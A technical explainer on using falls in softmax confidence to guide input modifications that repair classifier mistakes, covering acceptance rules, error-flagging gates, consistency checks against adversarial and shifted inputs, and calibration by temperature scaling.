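# Using drops in softmax confidence to guide input modification, and how far to trust them

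## What a fall in confidence measures

One way to correct a classifier's mistakes without retraining it is to modify the input, using softmax confidence as a guide. A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of an animal for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Retraining on more data may help when labels are wrong, but it takes time and money, and the user may not have access to the model's weights. The user can instead change the input a little, by rotating the photograph or swapping a word in the review, then run the classifier again and check whether the probability of its original label has fallen. A fall might mean that the change has made the classifier less confident in a wrong label, but it might equally mean that the change has made a good photograph harder to recognize.

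### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a typical neural classifier computes one real number per label, called a logit. Logits may be negative or large, and they have no natural unit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / [exp(z_1(x)) + … + exp(z_K(x))]

Here x is the input, K is the number of labels and z_k(x) is the logit of label k. The probabilities p_k lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The classifier predicts the label with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines confidence this way, but also warns against taking the word literally. A classifier can label a doctored picture a panda with 99% confidence when any person would call it an ostrich. A separate calibration check is needed to tell whether predictions made with confidence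 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because the ratio of two probabilities, p_j/p_k, equals exp(z_j − z_k). Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. A label can even lose probability while its own logit rises, if the other labels' logits rise more.

When confidence is very high, rounding can hide changes in the logits. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) points out that computers store probabilities with limited precision, so once the top probability has rounded to 1, further growth in its logit doesn't change the stored value. Rounding can also hide a fall. If the top label's lead over its only serious rival shrinks from 40 logits to 20, 32-bit arithmetic gives a confidence of exactly 1 both times.

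### The procedure and its two acceptance rules

The repair procedure has five steps.

1. Predict: run the classifier on x and record the winning label and its probability. This label is the original prediction.
2. Modify: make a changed input x′, for instance with a synonym, a rewrite, a rotation or a small pixel change.
3. Compare: run the classifier on x′ and set the new probabilities beside the old ones.
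4. Accept or reject: apply a test, the acceptance rule, to decide whether x′ counts.
5. Relabel: if x′ passes, its label replaces the original prediction. Otherwise the original stands.

People usually try many modifications on one input, which creates further problems. Each modification can change a wrong label to the right one (a correction), change the right label to a wrong one (damage), replace one wrong label with another, or leave the label unchanged.

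*Guided Perturbations* (Sankaranarayanan, Jain and Lim, 2017) describes an early method related to this procedure, for networks that label every pixel of an image. The method treats the network's own top label at each pixel as the truth, computes the gradient of the resulting error with respect to the image, shifts the image slightly along that gradient, and runs the network again. It has no acceptance test, so every pixel takes its new label. On 346 images from the PASCAL VOC 2012 benchmark, one network's score rose from 62.1 to 64.7 on mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. Many pixels deep inside objects were corrected, but a smaller number, mostly along the boundaries, went from right to wrong, and a user without the true labels could not have located these new errors.

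When the procedure does include a test, it usually uses one of two rules, which are easy to confuse. The drop rule accepts a modification if it lowers the probability of the original prediction. The top-confidence rule accepts a modification if the top label on x′, which may differ from the original, has a higher probability than the top label had on x. *Intelligent Multi-View Test Time Augmentation* (2024) follows the logic of the top-confidence rule. For each training image, it picks the altered view with the lowest predictive uncertainty, and it counts which views are picked most often for each class.

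The top-confidence rule makes sense if confident answers tend to be right. That assumption is awkward when repairing errors, because the model may already be confident in the wrong answer. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) examined 168 visual questions that a vision-language model answered correctly on clean images and wrongly on corrupted ones. On the corrupted images, a wrong option led the correct one by an average of 0.258. Pushing confidence up from there strengthens the wrong answer. The drop rule at least pushes away from the suspect label, but it doesn't specify which label should replace it.

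### What the drop contains

Write p_orig for the probability of the original prediction. The confidence drop is

D = p_orig(x) − p_orig(x′)

Both terms of D use the probability of the same label, even if another label has the highest probability on x′. An easy mistake in code is to subtract the maximum probability on x′ from the maximum on x. Kalita and Singh (2026) note in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a score comparing maxima can show almost no change when the prediction switches from one class to another at the same confidence. For example, if the prediction changes from cat at 0.70 to dog at 0.70, and cat falls to 0.20, the difference between the maxima is zero, but D is 0.50.

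Several groups working on problems other than repair have arrived at this formula, and they interpret it differently. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define a word's importance as the drop in confidence when it is deleted. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) calls the quantity the pseudo-label probability difference. Its method cuts an image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the object's shape, and treats a large drop as evidence for the prediction because the model must have relied on that shape. Phuong, Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, compute the drop under two kinds of change. They consider a prediction likely correct if its confidence falls sharply when the patches are shuffled but holds steady when the visual style changes, and likely incorrect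 if the reverse happens. A drop of 0.30 can therefore count for or against the original label, depending on how the image was changed.

A little algebra shows why D cannot settle the matter alone. The probabilities sum to 1 before the modification and to 1 after it, so whatever the original label loses, the other labels gain between them:

D = sum over all k ≠ orig of [p_k(x′) − p_k(x)]

The other labels gain this probability in total, though any one of them may lose some. D measures how much probability the original label lost, but not which labels gained it.

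A fall in confidence also does not always show whether the prediction changed. If the original label still has a probability above 1/2, no other label can beat it. If its probability is below 1/K, where K is the number of labels, another label must be ahead, because the K probabilities average 1/K. Between those two values, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. This uncertain range is 0.33 to 0.50 with three labels and 0.001 to 0.50 with a thousand, and the latter covers most of the confidence values a search will encounter.

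With two labels, the prediction changes exactly when confidence in the original label falls below one half. If the original prediction was wrong, any change corrects it, because the only other label is the true one. A change would also make a correct prediction wrong, so the user still has to know whether the original was correct. With three or more labels, a change from one wrong label can land on another wrong label.

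Schneider (2025), in *Focus on Likely Classes for Test-Time Prediction*, notes that probability is commonly concentrated in the top two classes, which makes many problems with a large number of classes look almost like two-class problems. This is somewhat reassuring, but only for inputs whose true class is one of those two.

### Three edits with the same drop

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox. Three different edits each lower the cat score to 0.40, so the drop in confidence, D, is 0.30 for each.

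| Input | Cat | Dog | Fox | Prediction | If the truth is dog | If the truth is cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | cat | wrong | right |
| Edit A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | dog | correction | damage |
| Edit B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | fox | a different error | damage |
| Edit C | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | cat | still wrong | still right |

If the photograph shows a dog, edit A corrects the prediction, edit B replaces one wrong prediction with another, and edit C only flattens the distribution. If it shows a cat, A and B both make a correct prediction wrong. Ranking edits by the size of the drop gives no basis for choosing among the three.

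The drop rule accepts all three edits. The top-confidence rule rejects them all, including the useful one, because the winning probability falls from 0.70 to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. If an edit had instead raised the probability of cat to 0.85, the drop rule would have rejected it and the top-confidence rule would have accepted it.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually only slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Incorrect by Construction*, Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) write the search for one as an optimisation problem. Given an input x that the network labels correctly, the goal is to find the smallest change Δx that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label to x + Δx. In their demonstration, a small network correctly classified a handwritten 1, and the search found a change that made the network classify it as a 7.

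They then observe that the same search can also correct a mistake. Given an input the network gets wrong, with the right label as the target, the solver searches for the smallest change that makes the network output that label. The mathematics is the same as in the attack, but the repair requires knowing the right label, which nobody does at test time. So finding a small edit that turns "cat" into "dog" is weak evidence that the photograph shows a dog, because an attacker could often find such an edit for a photograph of a cat.

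*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a large family of image classifiers under the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that shifts every pixel one small step. As the attack grew stronger, average confidence fell on images that the networks labelled correctly. On images they labelled incorrectly, it rose at first and fell only under stronger attacks. Under a mild attack, falling confidence was therefore associated with correct labels, which is the opposite of what someone looking for errors would want.

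### Where a drop comes from

An edit changes the predicted label when another label's logit gains on the original label's logit by at least the gap between them. Kalita and Singh call the gap between the original label's logit and the next highest the margin. In the photograph above, the margin between cat and dog is the logarithm of 0.70/0.20, or about 1.25. The gap can close because the original label's logit falls, the other label's logit rises, or both, and these correspond to different changes in the input.

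Confidence may fall because the edit removed evidence for the old label. For example, cropping out a pair of pointed ears might lower only the cat logit. Dog and fox would then keep their two-to-one ratio, so when cat reached 0.40, dog would be at 0.40 and fox at 0.20. Any further fall would change the prediction to dog. If an edit only removes evidence for the old label, the prediction can change only to the runner-up, so a repair that relies on such removal can work only when the runner-up is the correct label.

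Confidence in cat may instead fall because the edit added evidence for another label. If the edit introduces something that looks like a dog's lead and raises only the dog logit, cat falls to 0.40, with dog at about 0.54 and fox at about 0.06. Cat loses exactly as much probability as in the previous case, although the evidence for it has not changed. Real edits seldom change only one logit because, as Schneider stresses, classes share features, and disturbing one shared feature moves several logits together.

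Confidence may also fall because the edit produced an input unlike anything in the training data. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) raises this problem with a standard test of explanation methods, in which researchers delete the supposedly important pixels and measure how far the probability falls. After enough deletion, the picture no longer resembles a training image and the probability is no longer reliable. Part of the fall may then come from the picture being unfamiliar, and only the rest from the importance of the missing pixels.

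The last possibility is that the edit changed the meaning. If a rewrite turns "not bad at all" into "bad", a good sentiment classifier should change its answer. The new label may be right for the edited sentence, but it is not a correction, because it is wrong for the sentence the user asked about.

The method is based on the hope that wrong predictions are less stable than right ones. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, illustrate this with two images that have the same confidence, one misclassified and one classified correctly. Across transformed copies, the softmax values fluctuate for the misclassified image but stay relatively stable for the other. They trained a second classifier on such responses to detect errors.

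Kalita and Singh's later results suggest that, on clean images, logit movement adds little once the original confidence is known. When they compared clean images with similar margins, the size of the movement barely separated right predictions from wrong ones, scoring 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Movement did carry extra information under noise-type corruption of natural images and under adversarial attack, where the original confidence was misleading. On ordinary inputs, a fragile prediction seems to be mostly a low-margin prediction, and the margin is already available from the classifier's first output.

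The absence of a drop also does not show that the evidence is intact. In *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026), masking the parts of an image that a question depended on lowered a model's accuracy from 0.642 to 0.358. Average confidence also fell, but confidence rose in 307 of the 704 individual masking steps. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), cutting a video from 18 frames to 6 raised the probability of the top answer by 0.6%.

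Feng and colleagues kept deleting the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. A question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on shrank to the word "did", and confidence in the answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A procedure that checks only for drops in confidence would not have flagged any of these deletions.

What a user of the method needs to know is how probable a correction is, given a drop. That probability is a product:

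P(correction | drop) = P(original wrong | drop) × P(label changes | original wrong, drop) × P(new label right | label changes, original wrong, drop)

If the photograph shows a dog, edit C fails because the label stays "cat", and edit B fails because the label changes to "fox". If the photograph shows a cat, the original label was already correct, so the same 0.30 drop in confidence can only leave it unchanged or make it wrong.

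## Deciding which predictions to try to correct

A decent classifier gets most of its predictions right, and modifying the inputs can't improve those. So before choosing how to modify an input, the user needs a test, called the gate, for whether to modify it at all.

### When the error rate is too low for repair

Let e be the share of predictions that are wrong, a the share of wrong predictions that the procedure corrects, and b the share of right predictions that it damages. Then

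change in accuracy = e·a − (1 − e)·b

Replacing one wrong label with another leaves accuracy where it was, so it has no term in the formula.

A procedure that corrects a fraction a = 0.56 of errors and spoils a fraction b = 0.05 of correct predictions raises accuracy only if the classifier's error rate is above b/(a + b) = 0.05/0.61, or 8.2%. On 1,000 predictions with 100 errors, it corrects 56 and spoils 45, so accuracy rises by 1.1 points. With 50 errors, it corrects 28 and spoils about 48, so accuracy falls by about 2 points. For a classifier that is 99% accurate, b would have to be below 0.6% for the same a to raise accuracy.

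A gate can rescue the procedure by keeping it away from right answers. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTHE*, work out the conditions in a different setting. They study harnesses, the programs around a language model that prepare its inputs, run its tools and check its outputs. Their system rewrites the harness while it works through unlabelled test tasks, and their analysis covers edits that act only when some check fires. It uses four quantities:

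- m, the share of cases in which the check fires
- π, its precision, meaning the share of those cases that were wrong
- r, the share of the flagged errors that the edit repairs
- u, the share of the flagged right answers that the edit breaks

If the edit changes only flagged cases, accuracy changes by m[π·r − (1 − π)·u]. This is equivalent to the earlier formula with a = d·r and b = f·u, where d is the share of errors that the gate flags and f is the share of right answers that it flags.

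The edit helps only if π is greater than u/(r + u). With r = 0.56 and u = 0.05, this threshold is again 8.2%, but it now applies only to the flagged inputs. A classifier with a 5% error rate can therefore still benefit from repair if more than 8.2% of the predictions the gate flags are wrong.

Correcting predictions is safest when a check flags only errors. Nie and colleagues prove that accuracy then cannot fall, because the edits never change a right answer. For example, if a handwriting classifier reads a date as 31 April, the reading must be wrong, so changing it cannot reduce accuracy. They also prove that an edited prediction can pass the check and still be wrong. Changing the date to 30 April gives a valid date, but the writer may have meant 21 April. Most classifiers have no such check, so their users must rely on signals that sometimes flag right answers.

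The error rate also matters when interpreting published gains. Nie and colleagues' system raised accuracy from 12.7% to 48.7% on 50 database questions. They had picked those questions from ones the original harness repeatedly missed, so about 87% of its answers were wrong and there were few correct answers for repair to break. That gain doesn't show what repair would do for a classifier that is right 95% of the time.

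### Confidence, margin and entropy as gates

The simplest rule is to modify an input when the classifier's confidence in its prediction falls below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this confidence score, the maximum softmax probability, as the baseline for detecting misclassifications. It also reported the average confidence of wrong predictions to show that the score is misleading when read by itself. The score can still help detect errors because confidence can be too high everywhere and yet be lower, on the whole, for wrong predictions than for right ones.

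Researchers usually compare such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct prediction. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

Margin and entropy can be computed from the same output as confidence. Margin is the difference between the two highest log-probabilities, and entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, is high when the probability is spread over many labels. All three scores give the same ranking when there are two labels, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose one photograph gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another gets 0.50 for the top label and 0.10 for each of five others. Both have a confidence of 0.50. The first is more suspect by margin (0.02 versus 1.61), while the second is more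 suspect by entropy (1.50 versus 0.74). The first looks like the better candidate for repair because a single rival label is nearly as probable as the top one.

In practice, the choice between confidence and entropy often matters little. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found an AUROC of 0.9230 for confidence and 0.9233 for entropy. A measure of how far an image's internal features lay from the average for its predicted class reached only 0.8224. Adding that distance to the other two signals lowered the combined score to 0.8814. These results come from one network with one random seed, tested on clean images.

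Gogulapati also shows how to set a threshold with labelled data. The method uses 1,000 labelled images held out from training and a list of thresholds fixed in advance. For each threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the error rate among the predictions that would pass unflagged. It then picks the threshold that passes the most predictions while keeping the bound at or below 5%. With entropy as the score, 84.82% of the 10,000 test images passed, and 2.05% of those were wrong. The network made 708 errors in all, so the 1,518 flagged images must have contained about 534 of them. That is three quarters of all the errors and 35% of the flagged images (the precision).

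Gogulapati did not attempt any repairs, but these counts show what a gate could do for the procedure with a = 0.56 and b = 0.05:

| Procedure | Errors corrected | Right labels damaged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 396 | 465 | −0.7 points |
| Gate, with the same rates among flagged images | 299 | 49 | +2.5 points |
| Gate, if only flagged images ever change label | 396 | 465 | −0.7 points |

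The second row is optimistic. The third is a warning, because flagged images have small margins, which also make their labels easy to change. If every label that changes belongs to a flagged image, the gate produces the same labels as no gate and only saves computing time. The truth probably lies between the two rows, so the user should measure r and u on labelled images that the gate has flagged, rather than reuse rates measured on all images. In this example, with r still at 0.56, the gain disappears if the procedure damages more than 30% of the flagged right answers.

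### Does instability reveal errors that confidence misses?

A gate could also test the prediction by modifying the input slightly and checking whether the output changes. Bahat and Shakhnarovich argued in 2018 that a classifier's output fluctuates more for images it misclassifies than for those it classifies correctly. They tested this on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that was about 70% accurate. They flipped and blurred each image, converted it to greyscale, and altered its contrast and brightness curve, then measured how much the whole set of probabilities changed.

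Fluctuation under a single transformation gave an AUROC between 0.708 (conversion to grey) and 0.809 (horizontal flip). Plain confidence, which the classifier already produces, gave 0.807, so even the best transformation only matched it. A small neural network trained on labelled errors reached 0.813 from the logits of the original image and 0.846 when it also had the logits of every transformed copy. The transformed copies therefore contained extra information, but a trained detector was needed to extract it.

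The pair later changed their method. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, average the probability of the original label over the original image and its transformed copies. A line of algebra connects this to the confidence drop:

average probability of the original label = original confidence − average drop

This approach uses the drop only to lower a prediction's confidence. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible ranking and 100 the best, the averaged score beat plain confidence by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, by 1.1 for the strongest of three ImageNet classifiers, and by 14.9 on photographs of house numbers. The transformations have to suit the data, though. Mirroring a digit makes it unnatural, and confidence on mirrored house numbers alone scored 38.6, against 68.1 for the unaltered pictures.

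In October 2026, Kalita and Singh tested on a much larger scale when consistency under modification carries information that the original softmax output lacks. They apply six mild changes to each image: a 2-degree rotation, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. They then compute three numbers.

- Label stability is the share of the six copies that keep the original label.
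- Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in the highest probability.
- The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus confidence deviation.

If five of six copies keep the label and the highest probability moves by 0.12 on average, label stability is 0.83 and the consistency score is about 0.86.

Their theory sets a minimum on how far the logits must move before a rival label can close the margin. If the modification moves the whole list of logits by a distance L (the square root of the summed squared changes), the most that a rival can gain on the original label is √2·L. That happens when the original logit falls and the rival's rises by the same amount while the other logits stay still. A label can therefore change only if

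margin ≤ √2·L

In the earlier cat-or-dog example, where the margin was 1.25, the logits must move by at least 0.89.

Therefore, only the movement L can add information that the original output lacks. Kalita and Singh prove that if right and wrong predictions with the same logits move in the same way, no score built from stability can improve on the best score built from the logits alone. They also found that movement barely separates right from wrong predictions among images with similar margins, which suggests that this condition nearly holds on clean images.

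The experiments fit the theory. They cover three sets of natural images and one of retinal scans, with three random seeds for each configuration and 201 evaluations in total. The models range from older convolutional networks to vision transformers. Some were "frozen", meaning that only a new final layer learned the task. These are the AUROC figures for detecting errors on clean images:

| Models | Confidence | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
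|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed group of 13 frozen models | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

The consistency score performed worse than confidence in every family, and on the frozen convolutional networks it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Because confidence deviation compares maxima, Kalita and Singh also tried a version based on the absolute value of the confidence drop. It scored 0.817, compared with 0.819 for the standard version.

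Kalita and Singh found no evidence that consistency checks matter most among confident predictions, where confidence itself might be expected to provide little information. Among predictions with confidence of at least 0.90, label stability scored 0.508, which is chance level, while the margin scored 0.773. The exact figures are rough because each run had only about 15 errors in this group.

One score built from modified copies, the average confidence over flipped and shifted versions of the image, did better. It reached 0.939 on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, against 0.920 for confidence on the original image. The two tied at 0.865 in the mixed group of 13 models. The averaged score is close to the 2020 method of Bahat and Shakhnarovich, and its results suggest that on ordinary images a drop is more useful for refining confidence than for replacing it.

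### Errors that stay put

Some wrong predictions are as stable as right ones, so a gate that looks for instability won't flag them. The clearest cases in Kalita and Singh's experiments are the retinal scans. A frozen ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, classified only 62.9% of them correctly, yet its prediction stayed the same for 91.3% of the modified copies. The second figure is a little inflated because the rotation left these small scans unchanged, but most of the errors remained under the other five changes too.

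A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans had the same problem in a milder form, with 75.3% accuracy and 95.3% label stability. This suggests that the problem isn't only due to features learned from everyday photographs being too crude for retinas. A mismatch in class frequencies better explains part of the problem. In the training data, 47% of scans were normal and 8% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina, while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. The frozen ResNet-18 recognized 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as any others.

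Kalita and Singh then adjusted the logits for the difference in class frequencies. For each class, they added the logarithm of its share in the test set minus the logarithm of its share in training. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of drusen scans recognized from 14% to 53% and shrank the gap between accuracy and consistency by about 40%, without modifying any scan. The full benefit depends on knowing the true class frequencies at test time, and estimating them from unlabelled scans closed less of the gap. Class frequencies are still worth checking before spending compute on a search over modifications.

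They also created the problem on purpose by cutting the training images of birds and cats in CIFAR-10 to 2% of the original number. A frozen ResNet-18 then recognized those classes only 9% of the time, and its labels for images of birds and cats stayed the same after 82% of the modifications.

Language models make similar errors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) defines a stubborn hallucination as a factually wrong answer that hardly changes when a little random noise is added to the numerical representation of the question. Well-learned facts are also stable under this noise, so stability can't be used to distinguish them from stubborn hallucinations.

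To isolate these cases, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions whose answers agreed in meaning. They then tested existing detectors, including semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. For Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.668 on all questions to 0.592 on the stubborn subset. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, it rose from 0.688 to 0.715. Agreement between samples therefore weakens these detectors only in some cases, and "collapse", the word Liew and colleagues use, is too strong for the full set of results.

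The paper's own detector treats the model's answer as correct and computes the gradient of the loss for that answer, meaning the direction and size of the parameter change that would make the answer more likely. It then repeats the calculation with noise added to the question. A large gradient whose direction changes under noise counts as evidence of an error. On the stubborn subset for Llama-3-8B, the detector scored 0.782 on SQuAD, but its 0.766 on Natural Questions was only slightly above the best rival's 0.761. The method needs access to the model's weights and may flag rare facts that the model has memorized correctly.

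Stubborn errors are hard to repair using confidence drops, even after a gate has found them. Mild modifications barely lower the model's confidence, which gives the search almost nothing to follow. Stronger modifications may lower it, but they may also lower confidence in facts the model has right. It makes more sense to hand such a case to a person or a different model than to modify the input more strongly.

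### Choosing a gate

For inputs that resemble the training data, the best starting point is a threshold on confidence or margin, which requires no computation beyond the first prediction. Margin is the better fit if the classifier has many labels and the procedure tends to move predictions to the runner-up. The threshold should be set using labelled examples. The user can start with the least confident inputs and raise the threshold as long as the next group's error rate is above u/(r + u), with r and u measured on that group.

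Kalita and Singh also show how to exempt some inputs from the search. For each image in an unlabelled calibration set, the user records √2 times the largest logit movement under the planned modifications, then finds the value that about 95% of the images do not exceed. A new image is exempt if its margin is above this value. If the new images come from the same source as the calibration set, the chance that an image is exempt and would have changed label is at most 5%. The highest rate observed in 84 runs was 0.3%. Exempt images were classified correctly 98.9% of the time, against 82.6% for the rest. The share of images exempted ranged from 1.2% on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks to 63.5% on STL-10 with transformers.

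The error rate usually rises under distribution shift, which makes repair easier to justify, but the old threshold may no longer be suitable. Consistency checks help with some shifts. On images corrupted by noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38. Kalita and Singh found that on these images, a score computed from blurred copies alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on that noise. But on blurred images, the consistency score did worse than the margin.

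Training a detector to combine confidence with consistency did not solve this. The combination improved AUROC on noisy images by 0.067 when the detector was trained with labelled examples of other kinds of noise, but by only 0.002 when it was trained with examples of every corruption except noise. A consistency gate is therefore a reasonable choice when the kind of shift is known and labelled examples of it are available, but a poor choice for an unidentified shift.

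*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers a safer addition for unknown shifts. Shin and Kim point out that confidence compresses many internal features into one number. In a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions leave confidence almost unchanged. Their detector removes the 512 directions in which correctly classified training images vary most, then measures how far a new image lies from training images of its predicted class in the remaining directions. It combines this distance with confidence, using a weight tuned on ordinary labelled images. Removing those directions may explain why this distance helps when Gogulapati's did not, because according to Shin and Kim, distances in the full feature space mostly repeat information already in confidence.

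The combined score matched or beat confidence on the main measure in 382 of 385 combinations of model and shift. The three shortfalls were tiny, but the gains were often tiny too. Average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for the weakest of three networks and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the strongest. The detector needs access to internal features, and it cannot flag a shifted image that looks typical of the wrong class. If those features are unavailable, the fallback is confidence with a newly set threshold.

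Adversarial inputs need a different gate, because the attacker has usually made the wrong label look confident. Kalita and Singh attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels slightly to increase the error. With changes of at most 2 levels on the 255-level brightness scale, confidence separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.370, which is worse than chance. A gate that flags low confidence would therefore tend to modify clean images and leave attacked ones unchanged. The consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.829. Measuring how much the internal features move under the same six modifications reached 0.914, and is the best choice where those features are available.

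This protection weakens if the attacker knows about the gate. Kalita and Singh also ran attacks designed to produce stable predictions as well as errors. With a heavy reward for stability, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but only 6% of attacks at a limit of 4 brightness levels changed the label. With a lighter reward, 70% succeeded and the consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.67. An attacker who accepts some failures can get many images past the gate. Where attacks are likely, an image that passes should not count as safe, and it is better to send one that fails for review than to search automatically for a new label.

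## Checking that confidence values can be compared

The gate applies one confidence threshold to every input, and the confidence drop is the difference in confidence between an original and its modified copy. Both are reliable only if a given confidence value corresponds to the same accuracy on every kind of input. Suppose predictions with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time on ordinary photographs but only 60% on rotated ones. A photograph that scores 0.9 before and after rotation has a drop of zero, although the second 0.9 is much weaker evidence for the label.

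### Calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated classifier as one for which, at every confidence p,

P(label is right | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. Few inputs have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right predictions. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the n predictions:

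ECE = sum over bins of (n_b/n) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

Here is the calculation for 100 invented predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Above 0.9 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.09. Merging the first two bins gives one bin with average confidence 0.72 and accuracy 0.70, which lowers the ECE to 0.05 without changing any prediction. The ECE falls because the classifier is underconfident in one of the original bins and overconfident in the other, so the gaps nearly cancel.

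*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models used as judges, treats ECE as a secondary check and relies mainly on two scores that, unlike ECE, need no bins. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. Both scores also penalise uninformative predictions, which ECE can miss. If 70% of reviews are positive, a classifier that calls every review positive with confidence 0.70 has an ECE of zero but gives no information about any particular review.

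### One temperature for all inputs

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were usually overconfident. One with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They suggest that once a network labels almost all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making it more confident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature:

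p_k = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. On CIFAR-100 it cut the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%.

To fit T, the user runs the classifier on labelled examples kept out of training, finds the temperature with the lowest average log loss, and keeps it fixed. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this search has a single best answer as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on those examples. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit drives every confidence towards 1. A classifier can easily make no mistakes on a small set of examples, and a simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1. The method also works when a service returns only probabilities, because raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to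 1 gives the same result.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which preserves their order, so it never changes an input's predicted label. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. Preserving the labels is convenient for repair, because a more flexible adjustment could change some labels by itself, and the user would have to separate those changes from the ones the modifications caused.

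Temperature does change the size of a drop. Suppose a sentiment classifier with two labels reads two film reviews, and an edit halves the gap between the logits for each:

| | Logit gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Drop | Confidence at T = 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 6 to 3 | 0.998 to 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.953 to 0.818 | 0.135 |
| Second review | 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.646 to 0.574 | 0.071 | 0.574 to 0.537 | 0.037 |

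The second review has the larger drop at T = 1, but at T = 2 the first review's drop is more than three times the second's.

With three or more labels, changing the temperature can even reorder the edits to a single input by the size of their drops. The three edits to the cat photograph each gave a drop of 0.30. At T = 2 the drops become 0.14 for edit A, 0.15 for edit B and 0.16 for edit C. At T = 0.5 they are 0.53, 0.49 and 0.44. Edit A, the useful one if the photograph shows a dog, has the smallest drop at T = 2 and the largest at T = 0.5. Any threshold on the drop should therefore be set after fitting the temperature, and reset if the temperature changes.

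### Probabilities, log-odds and margins

Part of the trouble is saturation: near 0 and 1, large changes in the logits produce tiny changes in probability. Log-odds undo this compression.

log-odds = log[p/(1 − p)]

A search that ranks inputs by their drop in probability will favour those that were already uncertain, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is close to 1. A fall in confidence from 0.999 to 0.99 is 0.009 in probability and 2.31 in log-odds. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is more than ten times as large in probability, at 0.10, but only 0.41 in log-odds. For a small change in log-odds, the change in probability is roughly p(1 − p) times as large, where p is the confidence. That factor is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.60 and 0.001 at 0.999.

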